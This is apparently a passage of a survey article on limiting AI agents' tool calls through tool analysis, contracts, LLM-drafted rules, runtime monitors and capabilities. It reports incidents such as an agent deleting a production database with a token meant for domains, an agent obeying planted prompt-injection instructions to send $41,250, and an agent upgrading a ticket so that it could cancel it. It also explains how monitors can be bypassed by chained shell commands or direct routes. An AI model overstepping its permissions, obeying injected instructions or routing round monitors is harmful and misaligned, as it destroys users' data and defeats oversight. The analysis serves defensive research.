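One remedy is to analyze the tool itself instead of relying on its developer's description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it and considers everything the program could do. In the paper's example, a tool is described as writing text to a file, but it also sends usage statistics over the network. The analysis produces a short "synopsis" showing that the text can influence both a file and a network message. The client compares the synopsis with the user's policy before allowing a call.

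Static analysis can establish that a tool writes files, but not where, because the path arrives only with the call. It has to treat the tool as able to write anywhere, so a policy that allowed writes only in the user's project folder would reject the tool outright. Adam and colleagues solve this by having the tool's developer wrap each such operation in a small sandbox. The client sends limits with every call, and the sandbox checks the actual path or network address against them. A second analysis verifies that no operation bypasses the sandboxes and that the tool's code cannot alter the limits.

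The researchers tested this on one server written in Rust, using three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key. The combined system handled all six cases correctly. Analysis without sandboxes handled five and failed on the other because it blocked legitimate file writes. A single fixed sandbox around the whole server handled three. The researchers designed the cases and planted the hidden statistics themselves, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it would work on other people's tools.

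A client also needs proof that a remote server is running the code that was analysed. Adam and colleagues propose using special hardware for this, but their prototype does not include it. Many servers are written in Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse than Rust. The analysis also does not cover work that the tool hands to another system. For a tool that manages Railway volumes, it would report a network request to Railway whether the request listed the volumes or deleted one. The prototype's sandbox limits requests only by domain, so it could not separate the two either. The method therefore works best for effects on the machine where the tool runs, and would have done little against a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

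### A pinned version

A tool may also match its description when an operator approves it but change later. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) has the operator approve a contract for each tool. The contract fixes the tool's name, version, permissions and input schema, the most severe kind of side effect allowed, and whether a call needs confirmation. It also stores a cryptographic hash of the file that describes the service's interface. Any edit to the file changes the hash, so the system can detect the edit when it next starts. For each request, the system runs up to ten checks and decides whether to allow the call, warn, hold it for review or block it.

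Gupta tested the system on 45 requests he had constructed. It allowed the ten safe requests and flagged all 35 unsafe ones, blocking 29, holding three for review and letting three through with a warning. Checking the schema alone caught eight of the unsafe requests. Because the unsafe requests contained the kinds of fault the checks were designed to detect, the perfect score mainly confirms that the checks work as written.

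The side-effect check compares the contract with the request's own declarations, and the system skips the check if there are none. The system only returns a decision, which the client has to carry out.

A more basic gap is that a service can change its behaviour without changing its interface. Gupta's example is a read-only tool whose backend starts writing records while every declaration stays the same, and he accepts that such a call can pass. Railway made this kind of change in May, when it added a 48-hour delay to volumeDelete without changing the request. A hash of the interface would probably have been the same before and after. That change protected customers, but the hash would be no better at detecting one that removed the delay.

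### Contracts learned from behaviour

In *Contract2Tool*, a language model infers a tool's contract (its preconditions and effects) from its documentation and from traces of its runs, which record the state of the task before and after each call. The researchers tested this on 100 synthetic tools for which they already had correct contracts. They scored the results with F1, which drops for both wrong and missing entries and reaches 1.00 when there are none.

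Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects, and its contracts matched the correct ones exactly for 77% of the tools. Across the models tested, the average score for effects was lower with documentation but without traces (0.77) than with only the tool's name (0.86). For instance, a calendar search might be documented as returning a list of events when the next step needed one event's identifier. That identifier appeared in the traces.

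As that example also shows, an "effect" in this test is mostly something that a later step can use, such as an identifier or an updated event, so the 0.98 is weak evidence about damage. The traces came mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, with simulated tools that had no real files or accounts to harm. *Contract2Tool* recommends human review of learned contracts for high-risk actions such as deleting and sending.

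Static analysis may list effects that never happen, but observation can miss real ones because traces include only effects that have happened and that somebody recorded. If the traces for volumeDelete recorded only the list of volumes, the learned contract would include the removal of one volume but omit any effect on backups. Recording the backups as well would help only if at least one observed run had deleted a volume that had some.

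## Who writes the limits, and do they say what was meant?

Anyone can run Railway's volumeDelete call to find out whether it removes a volume's backups along with the volume, but no test of the software can show whether "The agent may delete only staging volumes" is the right limit, because that is a decision by the owner of the data. To write such a limit, someone has to work out which outcomes matter, express them in terms a program can check, and notice what the wording leaves out.

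### Starting from what people could lose

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method from fields such as aviation. STPA looks for accidents caused by bad interactions between parts that each work properly. In the paper's example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting with the user's approval, and every tool does what its description says, but the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment.

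The analyst first lists the people affected, here the user and the other attendees, and what each of them values. The analyst then restates each value as a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information, and attendees value timely communication, so another is hearing about a change late. Next, the analyst looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email, and decides which losses are serious enough to address. The analysis here produces two requirements. Notification emails may contain only essential event details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about every change.

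A program cannot check whether a detail is "essential", so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into rules about data flows and the order of calls. Under the first rule, an event's details are private to its attendees, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Under the second, one email to every attendee must directly follow each update. The system can treat a flow of data or a sequence of calls in four ways:

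| Treatment | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The system refuses it | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | The system requires it | An email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | The system permits it without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | The user decides | Including private information in an email |

These rules need information that MCP's optional hints don't provide. Doshi and colleagues would make every server label what its tools can do (read, write or execute), whether their data is confidential, and whether their output is trustworthy. The system could then stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. The server's author would write the labels, so they could be wrong in the same ways as the hints.

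The two rules also seem to conflict. The meeting's new time depends on the private appointment, so the first rule, read literally, makes the new time private too and bars the agent from sending the email that the second rule requires. The user could resolve this by confirming that the time is not private, but would have to confirm it each time a private event displaced a shared one.

Doshi and colleagues tested the method on a formal model written in Alloy, a logic-based language, rather than on a running agent. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. The analyser checks only for hazards the analyst has defined, so it would not reveal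 a loss the analyst left off the list.

### Limits drafted by language models

Many organisations already have written policies for their staff, and a language model can turn these into rules much faster than a safety engineer can. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often the resulting rules are defective, using τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a written policy for each business. A 26-billion-parameter model went through each policy five times and proposed rules for blocking tool calls. An ordinary program then checked whether each rule could work with the tools available.

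Of the 79 rules proposed for an airline, 29 (36.7%) were defective, as were 7 of the 53 (13.2%) for a retailer. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no tool could ever have been used. An airline rule required the customer's approval even to look up a flight's status. The program repaired or rejected the defective rules, merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in too few of the five runs, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked every call to the airline's tools.

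A rule can pass these checks and still not match the policy. A telecom company's policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error when they replayed recorded sessions and found that the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

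Another error was harder to find because the researchers had made it too. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The drafted rule blocked both, and so did the rule the researchers had written by hand to score the results. When they compared the two sets of rules on recorded calls, the hand-written set also blocked all 228 calls that the drafted set blocked, including those it should have allowed. They found the mistake after a second model, given the full policy, marked some of the refusals as wrong.

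Drafts can also be too loose. Even with the retail rules in force, 40 calls that broke the policy went through, 21 of them under two clauses for which the model had written no rule. Tightening a loose rule can keep the agent from completing ordinary tasks. In tests on a simulated Slack workspace, one drafted rule never blocked anything because it checked for an argument that the tools it guarded did not have. Replacing it with a broader rule cut the attacks that got through from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

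Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested whole policies instead of single rules. A model translated an airline policy into Datalog, a logic-based rule language, ten times. The model revised each translation until it matched a language-model judge's verdicts on recorded sessions, except those that a review found to be wrong. The researchers then ran an agent under each translation on three new tasks, five times per task. Success rates ranged from 53% to 100%, and only three of the ten translations reached the 100% achieved with a hand-written policy.

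In the five translations that Palumbo and colleagues analyse in detail, 8 of 75 runs failed, seven of them because the rules blocked legitimate cancellations. The main cause was that the model had applied a condition too widely. Under the policy, the customer's reason for cancelling matters only if the claim is based on travel insurance, but the translated rules required an acceptable reason for every cancellation. The recorded sessions contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge had marked all three as violations, so a rule against all cancellations would have matched all three verdicts.

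*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) covers general rules about who may use which records, not rules for agents' tools. A single prompt to Claude produced fully correct code for 15.3% of 372 policy statements. The rate was low mainly because the prompt produced no code for about four-fifths of the statements. A longer procedure with checks and repairs raised the rate to 50.3%. On the 77 statements for which both methods produced code, the single prompt's code was correct for 74.0% and the longer procedure's for 90.9%. Code counted as correct if it compiled and passed style checks and automatically generated tests, so code that misstated the policy could still count as correct.

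Some of the single prompt's errors were dropped conditions. Three of five rules that should have limited people to their own records omitted that limit, and four of nine omitted a condition about a record's status, such as "pending". These samples are tiny, but rules with such gaps would give people access that the policy denies them. Yu and colleagues also cite figures from AgentSpec, a 2025 system for enforcing rules on agents. For agents that control robots, its model-written rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they raised few false alarms but missed about 29% of the cases they should have caught.

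Users who write their own rules still depend on a system to match those rules to tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a language model labelled each tool with the kinds of action the tool could take, so that a rule about deletion would apply to every tool that deletes. The model got the main action right for 90.0% of tools and the full set of labels right for 72.5%. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them varied between runs. The paper concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

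### Rules built on a human-written ontology

In computing, an ontology is a structured description of the things and processes in a field and how they relate. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) has a human expert write one before a language model drafts any rules. The model then derives invariants from the policies in the ontology and the preconditions of each process. The expert can check the invariants by following a case from start to finish and looking for any forbidden step that none of them blocks.

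One of Sterling's examples is a public health programme in Arizona that limits how many urine drug tests it pays for. It covers up to three detailed laboratory tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days, and one every seven days for a patient who has been abstinent for 30 days or fewer. Suppose a patient has a clear laboratory test on 23 March, but a quick screening test on 26 March detects opioids, and the clinic orders a second laboratory test that day to confirm the result. A billing agent that still has the patient in the 90-day group will treat the second laboratory test as covered. But the screening result has moved the patient to the 30-day group, so a second laboratory test within seven days exceeds the limit. An ontology that links test results, abstinence and claims makes this dependency explicit, whereas a model drafting rules from the billing policy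 alone could easily miss it.

In Sterling's system, agents can only propose changes, and a central program commits a change only if every invariant still holds afterwards. He proves that this works even if the agents are malicious. His guarantee does not cover badly written invariants, which the system enforces as written. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses a different rule language, also concedes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Sterling has used his method in seven fields, which he calls a small sample, and gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether a human-written ontology leads to fewer mistakes than drafting directly from a policy.

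### A trip that meets every clause

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires an agent to prove that each call stays within an agreed contract, but it acknowledges that the contract may be wrong. For example, the clauses for a trip might call for a flight and a hotel but include no condition that ties the hotel to the city and days of the flight. An agent could then book a flight to Rome in May and a hotel in Oslo in June, and every call would comply with the contract.

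The paper's own sample contract, for a three-night trip, arguably has a similar gap. Besides a visa, its goal requires:

∀n ∈ {1, 2, 3}. ∃h, m. (h, n, m) ∈ booked

This means that for each night n there is a booking at some hotel h for some amount m. Other clauses limit total spending to 2,000 euros and require each hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. Three hotels in three different cities would satisfy all of these clauses as written.

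The proposed remedy is a "formalizer agent", a model that drafts the clauses, explains them in ordinary language and searches for outcomes that comply with them but that nobody would want. It might show the family a trip with mismatched dates and ask whether they would accept it. When they refuse, it can add the missing clause before anyone signs:

arrival date = check-in date, and flight destination = hotel city

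*Proof-Carrying Contracts* does not test this idea. A program can generate outcomes that satisfy a formula, but there may be millions of them, and the program has no formula for identifying the unwanted ones. The formalizer therefore has to guess which few to show, and may overlook the same things it missed when drafting the clauses. Palumbo and colleagues describe this risk in their own procedure, where the same model translates and judges, so a misreading repeated in both steps produces no disagreement. The search would also need to look for legitimate actions that the formula forbids. An example of a legitimate cancellation being refused would have revealed the fault in the cancellation rule.

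### Can a limit ever be complete?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that such gaps are unavoidable. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing more terms takes time and money, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. The paper applies this idea to the goals that designers give AI systems. In its example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room where a vase stands in the way, and breaking the vase does not affect the reward. A human worker would walk round the vase anyway, because law, custom and common sense supply the terms that an employment contract leaves out. A robot lacks this background unless its designers find a way to provide it.

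One reply is that a limit only has to exclude the worst outcomes, while a goal has to rank everything the agent might do. An enforced ban on deleting production volumes would have saved PocketOS's database, whatever else the agent did, and PocketOS could have set that ban without specifying how to fix a credential.

This reply works when people can name the harm in advance and the interface can recognise it. Deleting a volume is a single operation with a known target. The calendar agent's leak is harder to exclude because the harm is in the wording of an email, and the same words might be harmless to another recipient. Rules can also block one harm and still allow another, as Yu and colleagues found in tests on a simulated bank. Their rules blocked every payment to an attacker's account, the outcome they most wanted to prevent. But in 11 of 140 runs with one model, the agent followed the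 attacker's instructions and sent a total of $41,250 to people the user had paid before. Of this, $40,000 was sent during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The rules would also have allowed an agent to make these payments by mistake.

Limits also depend on assumptions about the software around them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites a study by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), as evidence that specifications and links to outside components can fail even in verified systems. The study examined three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had mathematically proved the core code correct. It found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, often because the developers had made wrong assumptions about, for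 example, the network. A few were in the specifications. The rule "the agent may delete only staging volumes" could fail in similar ways if the record of which volumes are in staging is wrong, or if the definition of "staging" includes a volume that a production service has started to use.

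## How can calls outside the specification be stopped?

A rule such as "the agent may delete only staging volumes" protects production data only if a program applies it to every deletion. The usual choice is a monitor, which sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call against the specification, and allows or blocks it. The alternative is to give the agent permissions so narrow that it cannot make the forbidden call.

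### What a monitor does with a call

When the agent proposes a call, the monitor intercepts it before it reaches the tool. The monitor finds the rules that mention the operation and evaluates them on the call's arguments and the trace so far. If every rule holds, the monitor forwards the call and adds the call and its result to the trace. If a rule fails, the monitor refuses the call and returns the reason, so the agent can correct the problem and try again. Some rules require a person to decide, in which case the monitor waits for an answer.

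A monitor works only if the agent has no other route to the resource. The PocketOS agent had another route, so a monitor in front of Railway's MCP server would not have intercepted its deletion request. An operator can close such routes by keeping the only credential inside the monitor, or by blocking the agent's network access to everything except the monitor. The service can also run the checks itself, which covers every route but requires the service's owner to cooperate.

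The monitor must also work out what a call would do, which is easy for volumeDelete but hard for a shell command. *Language-Based Agent Control* cites a fault reported in March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a call joined several shell commands, Claude Code checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands, so a forbidden command could run if it followed a harmless one. Even checking every command would miss a short Python program that opens a file the shell rules protect.

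### One rule on two traces

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that enforces rules over traces, and one of their examples comes from an airline's customer service. An agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up the same reservation:

∀ c₁: Cancel(x, reason). ∃ c₂: Lookup(x′). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x = x′

Every cancellation c₁ must come after a lookup c₂ of the same reservation (c₂ ≺ c₁). For example, if a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123, the agent must look up RES123 before cancelling it.

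| | Passing trace | Failing trace |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Look up RES123 | Look up RES456 |
| Step 2, proposed | Cancel RES123 | Cancel RES123 |
| Search of the trace | Step 1 is an earlier lookup of RES123 | The only earlier lookup is of RES456 |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

In both cases, Soteria's monitor copies the trace, adds the proposed cancellation without a result, and evaluates the rule on the copy. The failing trace contains a lookup, so a rule that only required "a lookup before any cancellation" would have allowed the cancellation. After the refusal, the agent can look up RES123 and propose the cancellation again, which the monitor then allows. The check searches a list and involves no theorem proving, so it takes very little time compared with a call to the model.

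The rule requires a lookup but does not depend on its result. Soteria's airline rules therefore also require an earlier check confirming that the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip. Another rule allows cancellation only in certain cases, such as when the ticket is business class. He et al. describe an agent, running without Soteria, that upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. They count this as a workaround that the policy does not permit, although the benchmark gave the run full credit. Their monitor would have blocked that cancellation because the agent had not checked for flown flights. But an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again, ran the check and then cancelled would satisfy both cancellation rules as written.

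### Checking a plan before acting

A monitor that refuses a call may leave the agent stuck, perhaps halfway through a task. Soteria tries to avoid this by having the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart written in a small programming language. Each step makes at most one call, and the results determine the next step. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan cannot reach a dead end, and that every path through it satisfies the policy rules.

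In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because no path checks whether any flights have already been flown, and it sends the error back to the model, which has eight retries. If none passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not verify.

The monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it, because the plan may be incomplete and the agent may not follow it. By default, the agent can make calls outside the plan as long as they break no rule. For instance, if the customer also asks about RES456, the agent can look it up even though the plan does not mention it. A strict mode blocks any call outside the plan.

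He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many kinds of tool. They chose Toolathlon tasks that involved files, documents and the command line. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, first with the written policy alone and then with Soteria. The percentages include completed tasks in which the model broke a rule.

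| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 → 60.0 | 27.2 → 35.1 | 11.6 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 → 62.0 | 37.7 → 45.6 | 14.0 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 → 70.0 | 38.6 → 56.1 | 16.3 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 → 88.0 | 53.5 → 90.4 | 30.2 → 18.6 |
| Rule violations, all models | 93 → 0 | 71 → 0 | 141 → 0 |

The researchers counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the zeros show only that the monitor works as designed. They don't measure harm that the rules leave out. Some violations are also harmless. The most common kind on Toolathlon was writing a file without first reading the folder or without reading the file back afterwards. Failing to read the folder first could destroy someone's work, but failing to read the file back changes nothing by itself.

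The monitor accounts for the zero violation counts, and the plans probably account for most of the extra completed tasks. In airline tests with the plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations and Gemini 22. In retail, Opus without Soteria often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and a plan that specified the next call fixed this problem. The gain in completed tasks comes from giving the agent directions, so it would presumably be smaller for a model that needs fewer of them.

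With Soteria, the number of Toolathlon tasks completed fell from 13 to 8 for Opus and from 7 to 4 for Haiku. This loss isn't visible in the paper's main claim, 1.7 times the success of the best alternatives, because that measure counts a completed task as a failure if the agent broke any rule. Soteria's advantage on the airline tasks also depends on the number of retries. With three retries instead of eight, GPT-5.4-mini with Soteria averaged 50.8% over five runs by that stricter measure, against 48.0% with AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlap.

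### Assumptions, guarantees and blame

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each rule into an assumption A about the agent's environment and a guarantee G about the agent's behaviour. The environment includes tool results, user input, granted permissions and the actions of other agents. The paper's system, ContrAgent, requires A → G, so the agent must meet the guarantee only when the assumption holds.

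For the customer with twenty volumes, a contract might be:

- **Assumption:** every list of volumes that the service returns states which environment each volume is in.
- **Guarantee:** the agent deletes only volumes that the latest list marks as staging.

ContrAgent gives separate verdicts on the agent and the environment. If the agent tries to delete a volume marked as production, the verdict is against the agent, and the monitor blocks the call. If the service returns a list without environments, the verdict is against the environment. The monitor can then withhold the list from the agent, although this does not undo anything the tool did to produce it. An operator should check the model and its instructions after a verdict against the agent, and the service after a verdict against the environment.

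This division helps with diagnosis, but it covers only what the monitor can observe. If the list wrongly marks the production volume as staging, the assumption and the guarantee both still hold as written. The agent can then delete the database without ContrAgent reporting a failure on either side. A verdict against the agent also covers only its calls, and does not show whether the model reasoned badly or a careless user gave it a misleading prompt.

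Blame is harder to assign when two agents share the account. Suppose agent 1's contract assumes that nobody else touches its volume, and agent 2 deletes the volume. Agent 1's report shows a failed assumption, but agent 2's report shows a violation only if agent 2's contract includes a matching guarantee. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards combining contracts in this way.

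The program also checks a set of contracts for conflicts before any agent runs. It looks for a trace in which every assumption and every guarantee holds. If there is none, it finds the smallest groups of contracts that clash and reports a conflict for each group whose assumptions could all be true at once. For example, a contract that requires an export in every session would clash with one that forbids exports. If the first contract instead required an export only before a deletion, the program would find no conflict, because a session with no deletions satisfies both contracts, even though together they ban all deletions. The two calendar rules in the previous section would also pass, because an agent that never moves a meeting breaks neither.

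Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark that gives agents written procedures in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the unguarded agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but handled only 32% of the forbidden ones correctly. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of the permitted tasks and handled 98% of the forbidden ones correctly. Putting the procedures in the prompt achieved 94% on forbidden tasks, but the agent then completed only 64% of the permitted ones. Using a second model to judge each call achieved 98% on forbidden tasks but reduced completion of permitted ones to 24%. Most of the permitted tasks that the agent no longer completed with ContrAgent were in healthcare, where it did not try again after a refusal, although it could have.

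Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and the prototype grew out of the company's software. The researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that determine which tasks are forbidden, so the 98% figure depends on having good rules. In a replay of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the contracts caught only 75.1%. The researchers attribute the rest to missing rules, because correcting the monitor's reading of the most important fact raised the figure by only 0.3 points.

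In another replay, of attacks that hide instructions in tool results, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, with one fewer ordinary task completed. But it identified legitimate recipients and targets using the benchmark's record of what each task should change, which a company deploying an agent would not have in advance.

### What no monitor can enforce

Some limits are out of reach for a monitor however well someone writes them. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised exactly which policies a program can enforce by watching another program run and halting it before a violation. Basin et al. (2012) summarise his result as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether the policy holds, and a trace that satisfies the policy must never contain a violation at any earlier point. Computer scientists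 call such a policy a safety property. In symbols, for a policy P and a trace σ:

if σ ∉ P, then σ has a finite prefix u such that no continuation of u is in P

The damage is certain once the agent completes the prefix u, so the monitor has to stop the agent just before then. The cancellation rule meets this condition because once an agent has cancelled RES123 without looking it up, no later lookup can correct the trace.

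A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Every deletion is eventually followed by an email to the volume's owner" by stopping calls. An agent that has deleted a volume and sent no email may still send one, so no call can prove that the agent has broken the rule. If the monitor stops the agent, it may stop one that was about to comply. Soteria and ContrAgent both check for unfinished duties when a session ends, and ContrAgent also reminds the agent of them. But by then the volume is gone, and the monitor can only report that the email is missing.

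Whoever writes the rule can often avoid the problem by requiring the email before the deletion. "No deletion before an email to the owner" is a safety property, and it gives the owner a chance to object. Requiring the email to be the next call after a deletion also helps, because the monitor can refuse any other call, but it cannot make the agent send the email if the agent stops. A monitor allowed to make its own calls could send the email itself.

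Soteria's plan check handles "eventually" requirements better because the verifier reads the whole plan and can reject any path in which the email is never sent. This guarantees that the plan includes sending the email, but an agent that abandons the plan halfway may still not send it.

Schneider's result also excludes policies that compare one trace with another. For example, the calendar agent must not reveal a private medical appointment. To check whether the agent's email depends on the appointment, a monitor would need to know what the agent would have written if the appointment had been something else, but it observes only the email the agent did write. A rule that refunds must not depend on a customer's ethnicity also requires comparing traces, since any single refusal might be justified.

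A monitor can enforce a stricter rule in place of such a policy, for example by refusing all outside email once the agent has read anything private. This rule is a safety property and prevents the leak, but it also blocks any harmless outside email the agent tries to send afterwards.

### Permissions that name their object

The monitors above judge calls after the agent proposes them. An older approach restricts which calls the agent can propose. Norm Hardy explained the reason for it in 1988 with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing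 records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It acted both on its own authority and on behalf of its users, but could not specify which authority it was using for each file. A rule letting the compiler write in the directory would have allowed the call, since the compiler needed that permission for its statistics.

A capability solves this because it is a token that both names a resource and grants a stated kind of access to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability to write to the file instead of a file name, and no user had one for the billing file. The customer with twenty volumes could likewise give an agent a single capability to delete volume v. If the deletion tool accepts only capabilities, the agent has no way to request the deletion of any of the other nineteen.

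Railway's API identifies a volume by its ID and grants permission through a separate token, so the PocketOS agent could use a token meant for managing domains to delete the production volume. A capability combines the identifier with the permission, and one limited to domains would not have let the agent delete the volume. Capabilities need to be narrow and should not outlast the job, because they do not help if somebody leaves a powerful one where the agent can find it.

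### Permissions that outlive their purpose

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that an agent needs for one step but keeps for the rest of the task. Its system, Portico, issues capabilities as temporary handles and revokes them when the step ends.

In his main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file, that file's tests and the command that runs them. When it finds that it must also change a second file, it requests access. The task's contract lists that file as available on request, so Portico issues handles for reading and writing it. After the agent makes its change and the tests pass, Portico revokes the handles and rejects any further attempt to use them. Throughout the task, Portico also refuses to let the agent read some packaging notes, because no rule in the contract covers them.

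Portico runs the tests itself and acts on the result. An agent cannot close or extend a permission by saying it has finished a step, or create one by explaining why it needs a file. The handles work only through Portico, so an agent that contacted a service directly could not use a copy left on disk. As with any monitor, though, Portico cannot limit actions taken through a shell or network connection that bypasses it.

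To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. Afterwards, Portico refused every attempt to read the temporary file again, while the other version allowed all ten, though those reads did no damage. In six more cases, he had a model use a temporary permission once and then follow a planted instruction to use it again to change a file, alter git data or contact an outside host. All six forbidden actions succeeded without revocation, and none succeeded with it.

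These results follow almost directly from the design. They confirm that revocation works but, as Santos-Grueiro says of the six cases, they can't be used to estimate how often an agent would misuse an old permission.

The loss in completed tasks is clearer. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents with Portico completed 161 of 185 runs, against 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. All runs with Portico stayed within the contract, while about 8% of those with the fixed list went outside it. With only the initial permissions and no way to request more, agents completed about a fifth of the runs. In 17 scenarios designed to tempt the agent towards forbidden files and actions, the fixed list allowed a violation in 82% of runs and Portico in none, though here too the contract that Portico enforced determined what counted as a violation.

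Results on real code are more mixed. In the main comparison, every agent completed all 14 tasks in well-known Python projects such as Flask without a violation, even with unrestricted access. In additional runs, Portico completed 31 of 42, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it, and some agents did not ask for a new one. When an agent stops because it lacks a permission, the user is inconvenienced but can see the problem. If this happens in a quarter of all tasks, the user may well switch revocation off.

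### Limits built into types

*Language-Based Agent Control* builds capabilities into the programming language in which the agent writes its actions. The bibliography agent described earlier could write only entries from DBLP because of the types of its three operations. The paper also limits file access with a type called Path. Each Path is a capability for one folder and everything below it. The agent's program receives a Path from the developer and can narrow it to a subfolder or a single file, but it cannot create one from ordinary text. A program that tries to read "/etc/passwd" by name therefore fails the type check, and the system rejects it before any of it runs.

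Type checking cannot catch every violation before the program runs. A link inside the permitted folder might lead to a file outside it, so the operation that narrows a Path follows links as the program runs and rejects any that lead outside the folder. An agent can also start a helper agent and give it a narrower Path than its own, but never a broader one.

This approach meets the condition that monitors depend on, because the agent has no shell and can act only through the operations the developer supplied. In the file version, the agent can only read, write and list files. An agent limited to these operations could still have found PocketOS's token if the token was in its folder, but it would have had no operation for sending the token to Railway. However, developers have to build the application in Haskell or a similar language and write an operation for everything the agent may need to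 do. The models coped well with the language, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model could not produce a program that passed the type check.

The paper's most direct evidence about accidents comes from its test of the bibliography agent. On 100 topics, an ordinary agent with web search wrote 1,002 citations, 19 of which had a wrong author, year or identifier. The typed agent wrote 925 citations with none of these errors. The paper reports no comparable experiment for the file capabilities.

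A larger test involving attacks used simulated Slack tasks and a library that tracks where data came from. When the agent reads an untrusted source such as a web page, its program loses the right to take actions that the source should not be able to influence. This is the kind of stricter rule that Schneider's result makes necessary, because it applies whether or not the page affected what the agent did next.

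All four models resisted every ordinary attack even without these policies, so the researchers simulated the worst case by forcing helper agents to follow any instructions planted in the data. Each model faced 735 attacks in this test. The models resisted between 425 and 621 of the attacks without the policies and all 735 with the policies.

The policies also prevented a lot of legitimate work. Under these attacks, they reduced the number of tasks completed, out of 735, from 523 to 351 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 557 to 312 for Claude Opus 4.8. The loss was just as large when there was no attack. Opus 4.7 completed 18 of the 21 ordinary tasks without the policies and 10 with them.

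## Can an agent be made to prove that a call stays within the limits?

A monitor must decide on its own whether to allow a call, so somebody must first write a rule that it can evaluate on the spot. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, shifts part of the work to the agent. The people involved state what must stay true, such as "total spending is at most 2,000 euros", and the agent must supply a mathematical proof with every call that the call keeps it true. A small program checks the proof, and the call runs only if the proof is correct.

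### Proof-carrying code

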